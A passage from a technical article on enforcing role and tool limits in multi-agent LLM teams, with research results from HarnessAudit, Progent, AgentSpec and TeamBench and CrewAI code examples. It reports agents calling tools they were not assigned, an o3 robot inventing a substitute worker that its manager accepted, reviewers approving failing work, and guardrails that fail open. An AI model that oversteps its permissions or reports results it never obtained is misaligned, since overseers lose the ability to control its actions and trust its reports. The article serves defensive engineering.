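The constant α sets the overall strength and was 1.2 for Qwen. If the detector gives a probability of 0.9, the program adds 1.08 times the steering vector, and at 0.05 it adds 0.06 times the vector. In the code reviewer's case, the estimated probability began to rise before the reviewer started writing code, so the program could intervene in time. The steered reviewer wrote only that the programmer should add the missing function.

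A constant push reduced oversteps further, to 5.92% of ChatDev tasks, but it also disturbed agents that were behaving properly and sometimes produced meaningless text. Preparing the steering took 16.4 GB of memory and about a ninth of the computation of fine-tuning. The main limitation is that a developer has to run the model on their own hardware and be able to change its activations, which rules out models available only through an API.

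Steering only makes an agent less likely to overstep its role, as a better prompt does. The role therefore does not become a code-checked or capability-bound rule, even though a program applies the steering.

### Whether fewer oversteps mean better work

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, all four methods improved the software. ChatDev's quality score rose from 0.755 with the original prompts to 0.813 with the added examples and 0.838 with steering. The score averages three measures: whether the code is free of placeholders, whether it runs, and how closely its embedding matches the request. It does not measure whether the program does what the user wanted.

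They also report that ChatDev tasks with an overstep had 21% lower quality and took 86% longer than tasks without one. This comparison doesn't show that the oversteps caused the difference, because a difficult task could both confuse the agents about their roles and lead to worse code.

Zhou and colleagues found much smaller gains in quality. With Qwen, fine-tuning cut the share of ChatDev tasks with oversteps from 81.33% to 15.54%, but quality rose only from 0.677 to 0.691, and the share of programs that ran fell slightly. With Llama, oversteps disappeared and quality rose from 0.617 to 0.676. Many of the oversteps were probably harmless to the finished program or were formatting errors, since removing most of them should otherwise have improved Qwen's quality score more.

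Cemri and colleagues made a different change to ChatDev with GPT-4o and raised its task success by 9.4%. They describe the change both as a workflow adjustment that gave the CEO agent the final say and as better role specifications, so it is unclear whether the gain came from the role text or the order of steps.

The quality of the product also doesn't show whether an overstep matters to a data team, because a reviewer's edit to the revenue note goes out unchecked even if it improves the note.

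### Frontier models with too many tools

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested larger, more recent models with HarnessAudit, a system that examines complete traces instead of final answers. Its 210 tasks cover eight areas, including finance, healthcare and office work, and each team has three to seven roles. In finance, for example, a relationship manager coordinates specialists such as a trader, a risk officer and a compliance analyst.

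For each role in each task, annotators labeled every available tool as required, forbidden or unnecessary. For example, a relationship manager that places a trade has used a forbidden tool. After the run, a program compares every tool call with these labels, so no model has to judge whether a breach occurred.

Under every harness tested, more than half of the agents in an average task committed at least one violation. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer versions have since replaced them, but they are far more capable than those used in the ChatDev experiments.

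However, this rate shows how agents behave when a developer gives them broad access and relies on the role to imply the limits, which is a common arrangement. It doesn't show how often they would break an explicit ban, because the agents saw their role prompts and their tools but not the lists of what each role could use. They had to infer their limits from a job description, and the lists were strict, allowing only 1,789 of 11,586 combinations of role and tool, or about 15%. A call to a tool that was merely unnecessary also counted as a violation.

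Liu and colleagues report most of their results as adherence scores. Each task starts with a score of 1 and loses 0.30 for each call to a forbidden tool and 0.15 for each call to an unnecessary one, down to a minimum of 0. The table separates ordinary tools from those that reach records or files. OpenClaw is a harness that runs models from different companies, while Codex and Claude Code are OpenAI's and Anthropic's own harnesses.

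| Model and harness | Ordinary tools | Tools that reach data | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenClaw | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenClaw | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.82 |

Four forbidden calls are enough to bring a task's score to 0, however many proper calls the team made, so a score of 0.14 does not mean that 86% of the calls were violations. This scoring also penalises activity. GPT-5.4 did worse in Codex than in OpenClaw partly because it took many more actions in Codex, where it also completed more of the work. Gemini had the best adherence and the lowest completion of the three models in the table.

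The same scoring complicates the comparison between teams and single agents. Single agents scored 0.91 for ordinary tools and 0.85 for tools that reach data, while teams scored 0.64 and 0.63. Liu and colleagues conclude that working in a team amplifies violations. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since a team of four or five agents makes more calls and all their penalties are subtracted from one score.

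Two of the findings do apply to data teams. In every configuration in the table, adherence was lowest for tools that reach data. And as in ChatDev, some roles were riskier than others. Agents that coordinated the team, had access to important records or carried out the final action committed more violations.

### A manager with another robot's tool

In a simulated hospital team built in CrewAI with GPT-4o, the prompt did state the limit. A manager agent was supposed to delegate to three robots, each with its own tool. One robot guided staff to patients' rooms, one collected information about staff, and one ran a shared display.

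In one run, the manager skipped the navigation robot and called the navigation tool itself. The researchers then gave the team written operating rules that reserved each tool for a named robot and prohibited the manager from using tools it had not been assigned. In a later run under these rules, the manager called the display robot's tool, then delegated the display task and passed on the data it had retrieved. Both of the manager's tool calls returned results, so the program had left both tools available to it regardless of the written rules.

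The manager also stepped outside its role by delegating its own work. Its instructions made it responsible for the final report on how the team had worked together, but it delegated the report to the display robot in one run and to the navigation robot in another. These are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

The researchers later rebuilt the team in AutoGen, giving each robot only its own tool and the manager none. Some role prompts worked well in this version. When the manager asked the navigation robot to contact a nurse and arrange a replacement for an unavailable worker, the robot replied that this was outside its scope.

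In another run, OpenAI's o3 model played the same robot, and its tool reported that worker 80 was unavailable. The robot said it had found a substitute, worker 82, and gave a location and a route, although the tool had returned nothing about worker 82. Finding replacements was not the robot's job, and it had no tool for doing so. The manager accepted the report and marked the task as a success.

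## Enforcing rules outside the model

Once the researchers had taken the navigation tool away from the hospital team's manager, the manager could not call it, regardless of its instructions. But no missing tool could stop a robot from inventing worker 82. A program can enforce a rule only where it handles the thing that would break the rule, such as a file, a tool call or a finished text. A CrewAI run has six such points:

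| Point in the run | CrewAI setting | What the program controls |
|---|---|---|
| Building the prompt | `inputs`, `context`, hooks around model calls | Which data reach the agent |
| Assigning tools | `tools` | Which operations the agent can request |
| A tool call | Hooks before and after the call | Whether the call runs, and with which arguments |
| The form of the answer | `response_model`, `output_pydantic` | Fields, types and ranges |
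| The finished answer | `guardrail`, `guardrails` | Whether the answer goes on to the next task |
| Approval | `human_input`, or a hook that asks a person | Whether the run continues without a person's consent |

### The data in the prompt

An agent cannot copy or leak data that never reach it. For the revenue team, a function can remove every document published after 15 October before the analyst starts. This takes little work for one table, but somebody has to record the publication dates. A filter can also remove too much, as it did when the reviewer had to judge figures without seeing the table.

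CrewAI lets developers change text before it reaches a model with hooks, functions that the framework calls at fixed points in a run. According to CrewAI's *Execution Hooks*, a hook before a model call can edit the messages, and a hook after a tool call can replace the result before the agent receives it. An example in *Tool Call Hooks* replaces email addresses and API keys with placeholders. It matches fixed patterns, so it would leave a customer's name in place.

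Filtering fails when the data can reach an agent by another route. For example, if a tool returns the customer's name and the analyst repeats it in the draft, the `context` setting passes the name to the validator.

### Tools and file permissions

If an agent has no tool for an operation, it cannot carry out that operation by mistake or because of an injected instruction. In CrewAI, developers can list tools for an agent or for a single task, and the task's list takes priority. A reviewer agent defined without tools can therefore still access the database if its task lists a database tool.

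This limit holds only if the program rejects requests for tools it did not offer. Weng and colleagues found that Goose, a popular open-source agent, accepted the names of tools it had not offered to the model.

A list of allowed tools can also fail if one of those tools is too broad. An analyst agent that can run Python code can delete a file without a delete tool. The operating system can prevent this for the source table by giving the agent's process read-only access to it. TeamBench uses container permissions to keep its roles separate.

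Such limits make the agent less flexible, because it can't take a legitimate step that nobody planned for. They are also rare. Among the constraints that Weng and colleagues judged to need a capability limit, only 25% had one. Another 40% had a code check instead, and 8% had only a prompt instruction.

### A check before a tool call runs

Sometimes an agent needs a tool but should use it only in certain ways. The revenue analyst might have a `read_file` tool that it may use only on the supplied table. In CrewAI, a hook can enforce this:

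```python
from crewai.hooks import on, HookAborted, InterceptionPoint

@on(InterceptionPoint.PRE_TOOL_CALL, tools=["read_file"])
def only_the_table(ctx):
    try:
        allowed = ctx.tool_input["path"] == "revenue.csv"
    except Exception:
        allowed = False
    if not allowed:
        raise HookAborted(reason="not the supplied table", source="data-rules")
```

The `try` block is necessary because CrewAI treats only `HookAborted` as a refusal. If a hook raises any other error, CrewAI discards the error and runs the tool, so that one faulty hook can't crash a run. This behavior, called failing open, makes sense for a hook that only writes a log, but it is the wrong default for a hook that enforces a data rule.

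If the tool's argument is actually called `file_path`, looking up `path` fails on every call. Because of the `try` block, the hook then blocks every call, and the developer notices the mistake in the first test. Without the `try` block, the hook would let every call through.

The `agents` filter can also fail silently. It limits a hook to agents with a particular role, so if someone changes the role from "Revenue Analyst" to "Senior Revenue Analyst", the hook may no longer apply to that agent.

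When a hook blocks a tool call, the run continues and the agent receives the message "Tool execution blocked by hook", followed by the tool's name. CrewAI records the developer's reason for the block in its telemetry but leaves it out of the message. The agent's prompt should therefore include the rule too, or the agent may waste several attempts on other forbidden files.

Other frameworks have similar hooks with different defaults. In GitHub's Copilot SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Copilot, a hook returns "allow" or "deny" and can include a reason. If it returns nothing, the tool runs. The SDK has a separate handler for permission requests. One of GitHub's examples sets this handler to approve everything and adds a hook that allows every call, so a developer who copies it gets a log of tool calls but no restrictions.

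*Lesson 5* of Strands Agents, an open-source library from Amazon, explains that hooks run regardless of the model's reasoning but block only the calls they check. A hook that blocks only `delete_file` won't prevent the model from overwriting files with another tool. When a hook does catch a call, it can cancel it and return the developer's message as the result, or pause the run until a person responds.

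When each dangerous tool needs its own check, it is easy to miss a tool. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business platform that sends every tool call through a single gateway. The gateway checks the format of the arguments, the user's permissions, the part of the business affected and the level of risk. It then looks for duplicate requests, runs the tool and logs the result.

They call bypassing the gateway "architecturally impossible", which is true only if no agent has another route to the same data, such as a code interpreter with network access. They also write that CrewAI, AutoGen and LangGraph enforce only soft constraints, but this is too sweeping for CrewAI, where tool lists and hooks are part of the program.

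### Writing the checks as rules

As the number of checks grows, scattered functions become hard to review. A rule language gathers them in one readable list. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduce one in which the cutoff rule could look like this:

```
rule @no_late_files
trigger read_file
check
    !published_by_cutoff
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The `trigger` line names the event that activates the rule. The rule takes effect only if all the conditions on the `check` lines are true. The exclamation mark means "not". The `enforce` line gives the response, which here is to ask the user. It could also stop the run, take some other action, or have the model re-examine its own plan.

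That last option returns the decision to the model, so code doesn't necessarily check a rule written in AgentSpec. The rule also depends on `published_by_cutoff`, a Python function that someone has to write. If that function returns "true" for files without a known date, the rule lets them all through.

Checking a rule takes a few milliseconds, while the tested agents ran for roughly 10 to 25 seconds. Blocked work is a bigger drawback than this delay. On household robot tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous action, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Wang and colleagues wrote those rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the result shows that the rule language can express such rules but doesn't show that it would stop a hazard nobody had described.

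The researchers also tested rules written by OpenAI's o1. For a coding agent, o1 received a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and its rules caught 87.26% of the rest. Some rules recognised only the sensitive files named in the examples. For a robot, a vague request about pouring liquids led o1 to ban all pouring, including watering a plant. A model asked to turn "use only approved sources" into code could also write a rule that is too narrow or too broad.

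Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, take the opposite approach to anything the developer has forgotten. In AgentSpec, a call runs unless a rule intervenes, whereas Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In the notation of their paper, the analyst's file access could look like this:

```
allow  read_file when path == "revenue.csv"
forbid read_file when not (path == "revenue.csv"),
       fallback return "Report data outside this file as unavailable."
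```

The first rule alone blocks every other file and tool. The second only changes the message the agent receives. Progent's default message includes the instruction to "try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This instruction works for an assistant sending email, but it could lead an analyst agent that lacks a figure to invent one.

A fixed list of rules doesn't suit an assistant whose tasks change all the time. Progent therefore has a model write a policy for each task and propose updates as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. The program applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

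*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

that is, if the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. A solver, a program that decides logical questions like this one exactly, makes the comparison. Any update that adds a permission needs approval. A document with injected instructions may lead the model to propose a dangerous permission, but the proposal can't take effect without approval.

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the success rate of injected instructions from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo test and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB test. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. Handwritten rules brought the ASB figure to zero. Both tests measured attacks, not the data errors an agent makes on its own. Shi and colleagues also tested a team of seven agents but gave the whole team one policy, so the experiment can't show how well separate policies keep agents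 in their roles.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when writing such policies, and that automatic updates still depend on the model to ignore malicious instructions. The solver partly addresses the second objection, but only if someone reviews the added permissions. In the main experiments, the program approved all of them.

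The defaults are worth comparing before choosing a mechanism, because they determine what happens in the case that the developer forgot:

| Mechanism | If no check reaches a decision | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI hook | The tool runs, even if the hook crashed | The agent receives a fixed message with the tool's name |
| Copilot SDK hook | The tool runs | The hook can give a reason |
| Strands hook | The tool runs | The agent receives the developer's message, or the run waits for a person |
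| AgentSpec | The tool runs | The run stops, the user decides, the model re-examines its plan, or another action runs |
| Progent | The program blocks the tool | The agent receives a reason, the user decides, or the run stops |

Blocking calls by default is practical for a team with a short, fixed job because the list of permitted calls is short, with one entry for the revenue analyst.

### A schema for the answer

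A schema formally describes the fields an answer must have, with a type and sometimes a range for each. CrewAI offers two main ways to request an answer that follows a schema. The developer guide *Task API and process types*, by codehalwell, recommends `response_model` when the model's provider supports it, because the provider then guarantees the format. Otherwise, it recommends `output_pydantic`.

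A schema takes little effort to add and makes later checks much easier, since code can read a field called `Q2` more reliably than a sentence about the second quarter. It can also remove an option, such as returning an edited note. A reviewer limited to a verdict and a reason could still write a new version of the note into the reason, but that does no harm if the program never publishes that field.

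A schema doesn't check whether a value is true, so it would accept 133.5 for Q3 even if that figure is wrong. The field for each quarter should accept either a number or the word "missing" so that the analyst can report a gap.

### A check on the finished answer

CrewAI calls the check on a finished task a guardrail, which a developer can write as a Python function or as a sentence. CrewAI runs a function on the output, and the function returns "true" with the text to pass on or "false" with an error message. If the guardrail is a sentence, CrewAI instead has the agent's own model judge whether the output satisfies it.

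The CrewAI documentation shows a word limit checked both by code and by a model. One example uses a Python function to count the words of a blog post and reject it if there are more than 200. Another uses a model to check that the post is "under 200 words and contain[s] no technical jargon". The model may be useful for recognising jargon, but counting words needs no judgment, and a function does it correctly every time.

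In a project's `crew.jsonc` file, a developer can easily leave enforcement to the model by accident. Typing "Every figure must match the table" into the `guardrail` field adds a second prompt, not code that compares the figures with the table.

CrewAI also has a ready-made guardrail against invented content, the *Hallucination Guardrail*, which is another model call. By default, it compares the answer with the task's `expected_output`. For the revenue note, that field describes the note but contains no figures, so the developer has to supply the table as reference text before the guardrail can check the note's figures.

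After a rejection, the agent receives the error message and tries again, up to three times by default. Retrying fixes many drafts, but it requires more model calls and gives bad drafts more chances to pass an unreliable check. Suppose a model used as a guardrail accepts 10% of bad drafts, and the analyst keeps producing bad ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that the first draft or one of the three retries passes is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A guardrail written as a function returns the same result every time it checks the same draft.

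An agent can pass a check without following the rule behind it. If the analyst is told only that 133.5 is not in the table, it may delete the figure and write that revenue rose every quarter, even though the table has no value for Q3. The error message should therefore include the permitted answer, for example "Q3 has no value in the table; write 'missing' and make no claim about it".

If a CrewAI task has both a `guardrail` and a `guardrails` setting, CrewAI ignores `guardrail`, so adding a list of style checks under `guardrails` can switch off the number check under `guardrail`. Developers should also test what their version does when the retries run out, because a version that passes on the last draft anyway would publish text the check had rejected.

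### A person's approval

Some decisions need a person, either because the action is too serious to approve automatically or because the rule requires judgment that code can't supply. If a CrewAI task has `human_input` turned on, a person reviews the agent's answer. A hook can also prompt a person for approval in the terminal before a particular tool runs.

The program can guarantee that nothing happens until the person answers, but it can't guarantee that they checked anything. The approval screen should therefore show the note, the list of figures and the table side by side.

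CrewAI can fail open here too. If the approval hook asks for input on a server with no terminal, and the request raises an ordinary error, CrewAI discards the error and runs the tool without approval. Catching the error and raising `HookAborted` prevents this. On the platform that Pan and Hou describe, the program instead saves the waiting task, so it is still waiting after a restart.

Asking a person to approve every step interrupts their work, and people who confirm dozens of harmless requests will probably stop reading them. In the AgentDojo test, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval, because the others added no permissions. When a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission, no attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% when the program approved everything.

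Another way to save effort is to match the amount of review to the risk. Pan and Hou score each task's risk from 0 to 1 using the type of operation, the number of objects it affects, whether it crosses a boundary between brands or locations, and how often similar tasks have failed. About 55% of their tasks get no review by a second agent, and 15% get the full review, which includes checking the result afterwards. They report that, compared with treating every task as high-risk, this cut delays by 46.8% and model costs by 58.2% and was just as safe. These figures come from their own platform.

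Their published formula also shows how a rule in code can fail. It assigns the middle level of review to any task that scores at most 0.60 or writes data, and the full level to the rest. A destructive change to every object across several brands scores at least 0.85 but gets only the middle level because it writes data, even though the paper's text reserves the full level for such changes. The deployed code may be correct, but code that followed the printed formula would make this error every time for such changes.

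### The five rules for the revenue note

The revenue team doesn't need all these mechanisms. Each rule can have the strongest protection that is easy to build:

| Rule | Level | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Use only figures from the table, or named sums of them | Code-checked | A Python guardrail on the analyst's task |
| Report a missing value as missing | Code-checked for figures, prompt-only for wording | The same guardrail, plus a person who reads the note |
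| Give figures exactly, each with its row | Code-checked | The same guardrail |
| Use nothing dated after the cutoff | Capability-bound for files | The table is in the prompt, and no agent has file or search tools |
| The reviewer may not edit the note | Capability-bound | The reviewer returns a verdict, and the program publishes the analyst's text |

The fourth rule needs no hook if the table fits in the prompt, because the analyst then doesn't need to open a file. The number check is meant to catch figures that come from the model's training data.

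The fifth rule requires one extra step in CrewAI because a crew returns the output of its last task, which here is the reviewer's verdict. The developer's code has to take the note from the drafting task and publish it only if the verdict is "APPROVE". A guardrail can change the text it passes on, so the code should publish the version that left the analyst's last guardrail.

For the other three rules, the analyst returns the note with two lists. One, called `cells`, has an entry for each quarter. The other, called `computed`, contains every sum in the note with the rows that went into it. The check then takes a few lines of pseudocode:

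```
for quarter in table:
    reject unless cells[quarter] == table[quarter]

allowed = every number in table
for item in computed:
    reject if a row in item.rows repeats or has no number
    reject unless item.value == sum of table[row] for row in item.rows
    add item.value to allowed

for figure in the revenue figures of note:
    reject unless figure in allowed
```

The draft with 133.5 fails at the first step because the table lists Q3 as "missing". If the analyst corrected the Q3 figure but kept the yearly total of 520.5, the draft would fail at the second step because one of the four rows has no number.

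The list of computed values lets the analyst report the total for the known quarters, 387, which doesn't appear in the table. A check that accepted only numbers from the table would reject a correct note containing this total, and the analyst would have to leave out a figure that readers may want.

Requiring the analyst to name the rows in a total gives the program a single sum to test and shows the reader which quarters the total includes. Without the row names, the program would have to check whether the number matches any sum of cells. That is harmless with three known quarters, which have only four possible sums of two or more (246, 261, 267 and 387). But a table with 20 numbers has 1,048,555 such sums, so many invented totals would match one by chance.

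The last step of the pseudocode is the hardest to write. The program has to recognise which numbers in the note are revenue figures, without counting the "1" in "Q1" or the year as revenue. It will miss a figure written out in words. It would also accept "Q2 revenue was 120", since 120 is in the table.

The developer can avoid most of this by having the program print the figures, for example "Q1 + Q2 + Q4: 387; Q3 missing", and reject any digits in the analyst's commentary. The commentary can still make a false claim in words. For a note that appears once a quarter, having a person read those two or three sentences is less work than adding another model call.

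### What 40 finished systems enforce

Weng and colleagues, whose October 2026 study supplied the three levels of assurance, examined how well existing systems choose and build such checks. They analysed 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where the code calls a language model and acts on the reply. The systems included coding agents, research assistants and the financial team TradingAgents.

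A missing check leaves no trace in the code, and someone who reads the code first may accept its omissions as normal. The researchers therefore used separate agents to list the constraints each model call needed and the constraints the code enforced. One agent described what each call had to achieve, without mentioning how the code did it, and a second listed the needed constraints from that description alone. A third listed the enforced constraints from the code alone, and a fourth compared the two lists. All four agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and human reviewers checked the steps in full or on samples, making 17,428 judgments in all.

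A list written this way for the revenue team would probably include "no yearly total if a quarter is missing", even if the existing code only checked that the analyst's reply had the right fields.

Overall, the programs enforced 78% of their constraints in code, but they never verified 67% of those that shaped the request to the model, such as instructions and output formats. A program can't check some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully. But 268 constraints in 27 systems existed only in the prompt, although they concerned things that code can always decide, such as the length of a list. For example, the market analyst in TradingAgents has to choose at most eight indicators from a list of exact names, while the program only tests whether the reply contains a tool call.

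Call sites often had checks but lacked the ones they needed. Code checked something both before and after the model call at 82% of the call sites, but only 5.3% satisfied every constraint on the independent list, and the median call site satisfied a third of them. The checks mostly tested whether a reply had the right form and seldom whether its content was acceptable. The code did not fully enforce 72% of the constraints on replies.

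Some checks fail open, meaning they allow an action when the check itself fails. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional feature that uses a model to check whether a tool call complies with a security policy. The function that reads the model's answer has six possible outcomes, and five of them allow the call, including when the answer is empty or unreadable. A second safeguard would block the call if the checker reported an error, but the function turns the error into an approval first.

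The 5.3% figure is strict because one unmet constraint fails the whole call site. It also depends on which constraints the agents and reviewers considered necessary, and other analysts might have chosen somewhat different ones. But the gap between 82% and 5.3% is too large for such differences to explain, and 15% of the expected constraints had no counterpart in the code.

Most of the gaps had no security consequences. For the gaps that could have them, the researchers ran the affected code and triggered 38 failures. Small code fixes that enforced the missing constraint stopped all 38, although 15 of the fixes left some related risk. Merely labelling untrusted text in the prompt was less reliable. Of three such fixes, one removed the problem, one changed nothing, and the third was tried where there was no effect to remove.

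The selection excluded gaps that could only cause a failed run or a poorer answer, which would usually rule out an invented revenue figure. The runtime tests therefore support enforcing security rules in code, but they don't measure how much checking numbers improves a report.

The study covered finished agents and excluded bare frameworks, where a developer has yet to decide what to check, so its results don't rate CrewAI or its competitors. It advises framework developers to make the safe choice the default by rejecting calls to any tool the program didn't offer and treating an unreadable answer as an error instead of falling back on free text.

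## Experiments that compare prompted rules with enforced ones

Small code fixes stopped all 38 security failures that Weng and colleagues had triggered in open-source agents. But stopping a breach doesn't necessarily improve the finished work. A developer who spends a week writing checks for the revenue team may still get notes of the same quality.

To measure the effect of enforcement, an experiment has to give both groups of agents the same written rule and enforce it for only one group. If one group never sees the rule, the result may only show the value of writing it down. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2026) made this second kind of comparison in *VERAFI*, with an agent that answers questions about company filings. They turned more than 80 financial rules, such as the formula for return on assets, into formal logic and put them in the agent's prompt. No program checked the answers against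 the rules, although the V in the system's name stands for "Verified".

A judge model scored factual correctness at 94.7% with these rules in the prompt, up from 90.4% without them. The test probably had only about 21 questions, since the hit rates for its document search are all multiples of 1/21. A gain of 4.3 percentage points would then be less than one question. The two prompts also differed in other ways. For example, only the one without the financial rules told the agent to state clearly when information was missing. The result is weak evidence that stating rules helps and no evidence about enforcing them.

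### Three agents in separate containers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, come closer to the right comparison. Their benchmark has 851 task templates, most of them bug reports from open-source software, for a team of a planner, an executor and a reviewer, which they call the Verifier. Each agent runs in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files and tools. The permissions are:

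| | Planner | Executor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirements | Read | No access | Read |
| Short brief | Read | Read | No access |
| Workspace with the code | No access | Read and write | Read |
| Executor's test logs | No access | Read and write | Read |
| Messages between agents | Read and write | Read and write | Read and write |
| Final verdict | No access | No access | Write |
| Running commands | No | Yes | No |

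These limits are built into what each agent can do. The full requirements aren't in the executor's container, so no command can open them there. No single agent can read the requirements, change the code and approve the result, so the planner has to pass on whatever the executor needs. In 161 tasks written for the benchmark, the critical requirements appear only in the document that the executor cannot read.

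A script grades the finished work by running a fixed list of checks. It gives a partial score between 0 and 1, and the work passes only if every check succeeds. No model takes part in the grading, so a reviewer cannot improve the result through persuasion.

To measure what each role contributes, Kim and colleagues run the same task under five conditions:

| Condition | Who reads the full requirements | Who edits the code | Who gives the verdict |
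|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | The single agent | The single agent | The single agent |
| Restricted | Nobody | The single agent | Nobody |
| Full team | Planner and reviewer | Executor | Reviewer |
| Team without a planner | Reviewer | Executor | Reviewer |
| Team without a reviewer | Planner | Executor | Nobody |

The restricted agent shows how far an executor gets without the requirements. An index then expresses how much of the missing performance the team recovers:

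(team score − restricted score) / (solo score − restricted score)

A value of 1 means the team does as well as one agent with full access. In one task, a project in several programming languages failed to build because its tools expected different file layouts, and only the requirements specified the correct layout. The restricted agent scored 0.10, the solo agent 0.45 and the team 1.00. The planner passed on the correct layout, and the reviewer rejected two attempts that broke the build. The formula gives an index of 0.90/0.35, or about 2.57, but the paper reports 2.00.

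Adding a reviewer had the opposite effect on a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The team's score fell from 0.33 to 0.25 because the reviewer asked for an unnecessary safeguard and the executor broke an existing test while adding it.

### The same roles with and without enforcement

For the comparison of prompted and enforced roles, Kim and colleagues fixed the design and the statistical tests in advance. They planned 450 runs, covering 25 tasks, three model families, two random seeds and three conditions. In the prompt-only condition, the agents had the same role prompts but shared their tools and message history. In the enforced condition, each agent had its own container and its own history. A third condition enforced the containers but kept the shared history. After exclusions, 400 valid runs remained:

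| Condition | Valid runs | Pass rate | Turns that broke a role rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 150 | 42.7% | 6.4% |
| Enforced | 148 | 40.5% | 6.2% |
| Enforced, shared history | 102 | 48.0% | 8.9% |

Enforcement did not significantly change the pass rate. The confidence interval around each of the first two rates is about 16 percentage points wide, so enforcement could still raise or lower the pass rate by several points. But the experiment provides no evidence that separating the roles by itself produces more correct work.

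The overall rate of role violations barely changed either, but the mix of violations did. Under enforcement, the reviewer's attempts to edit the code fell from 256 to 72, and those 72 could not change anything because the reviewer's copy of the workspace was read-only. Events in which the executor did the planning rose from 261 to 416. The two kinds combined fell only from 517 to 488.

The executor may have planned more because it could not see the requirements or the planner's conversation and had to fill the gaps itself. In a separate analysis of 792 runs, the planner's messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executor's tool calls and their results. The permissions controlled who could edit a file but could not ensure that the planner's instructions reached the code.

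The enforced condition also differs from the prompt-only one in both tools and message history. A third condition was meant to separate their effects, but a usage limit on Gemini 3 Flash removed 48 of its 150 runs. Counting those runs as failures lowers the third condition's pass rate from 48.0% to 32.7%, so that part of the experiment is inconclusive. The drop in reviewer edits may therefore come partly from the separate histories. Many of the edit attempts could also come from the same few runs, which makes the ratio of 3.6 to 1 less certain than it appears from the counts.

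### What the reviewers approved

Keeping the reviewer away from the code makes its verdict independent of the executor's work, but the verdict can still be wrong. To measure this, Kim and colleagues assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini to the three roles in all 27 possible combinations. Of 2,025 runs, 1,083 ended with a verdict, which could be compared with the script's grade:

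| Reviewer | Failing work approved | Passing work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.3% | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0% | 18.6% |
| All three | 49.4% | 6.6% |

Reviewers approved 384 of 778 failing submissions, an overall false acceptance rate of 49.4%. The other 942 runs had no valid verdict because of timeouts, harness errors or reviewers that never finished. Counting each of these as failing work that the reviewer did not approve lowers the rate to 22.3% (384 of 1,720). The first rate indicates how far to trust the approval process when the reviewer returns a verdict. The second is closer to the risk that bad work gets through the whole system, provided that the harness treats a missing verdict as a rejection.

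Some reviewers approved the work without opening the executor's logs. Others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished, or started changing the code instead of judging it. The reviewers' permissions may have contributed to these errors, because they could not run tests and had to rely on logs written by the agent they were checking. A developer who removes a reviewer's editing tool should still give the reviewer a way to test the work.

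The grading script may also have rejected some correct work. On the subset of tasks whose grading passed an audit, the false acceptance rate was 38.7%. All three models are small and now dated, so current models may have lower rates. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for a team that relies on the reviewer alone.

People made the same mistake in a small pilot study. In 17 sessions that paired one person with two agents, the person approved the work 16 times, but only 4 submissions passed all of the script's checks. The typical session lasted three minutes and involved two recorded actions. Problems with regrading the files may have caused some correct submissions to fail, so the exact gap is uncertain.

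### Where a team beat a single agent

On 155 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash in every role, the full team scored on average only 0.5 points higher than the solo agent, on a 100-point scale. On the 20% of tasks where the solo agent did worst, the team scored 15.7 points higher, and on the next 20% it scored 8.8 points higher. In each of the other three groups of 20%, it scored between 6.8 and 10.1 points lower.

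Removing the reviewer raised the team's average score by 5.5 points, while adding the planner raised it by 2.4. Kim and colleagues conclude that planning helps when a single agent can't make progress, and that reviewers hurt results when the executor would have succeeded anyway. The Django example fits that explanation. But Gemini 3 Flash was the least accurate of the three reviewers, so a more accurate one might not cause the same loss.

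Some of the pattern would appear even if the "team" were another solo agent, because the analysis sorts tasks by the solo agent's score and then compares the team with that same score. If the solo agent does badly on a task through bad luck, the task lands in the lowest fifth, and almost any second attempt will look like an improvement. Lucky successes have the opposite effect at the top. Luck does matter in this benchmark, since 28.9% of the combinations of team and task in the mixed-model experiment changed outcome between seeds.

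The pass rates on a separate set of 90 tasks raise another doubt:

| Model | Solo | Single agent without the requirements | Full team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.9% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.3% | 23.3% | 28.9% |

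Sonnet's team beat the solo agent by 20 points, but a single agent that never saw the full requirements did as well as the team. With GPT-5.4 and Haiku, that restricted agent did better than the team. Something about the solo setup seems to have held these three models back, so the team's advantage over the solo agent is poor evidence that dividing the work helps.

### Rewriting messages before the team reads them

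Containers limit an agent's access to files and tools, but an agent can also step outside its role in a message, for example when a reviewer starts issuing a new plan. *ATC* (Agent Trajectory Control; Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) checks each message for this before the rest of the team receives it.

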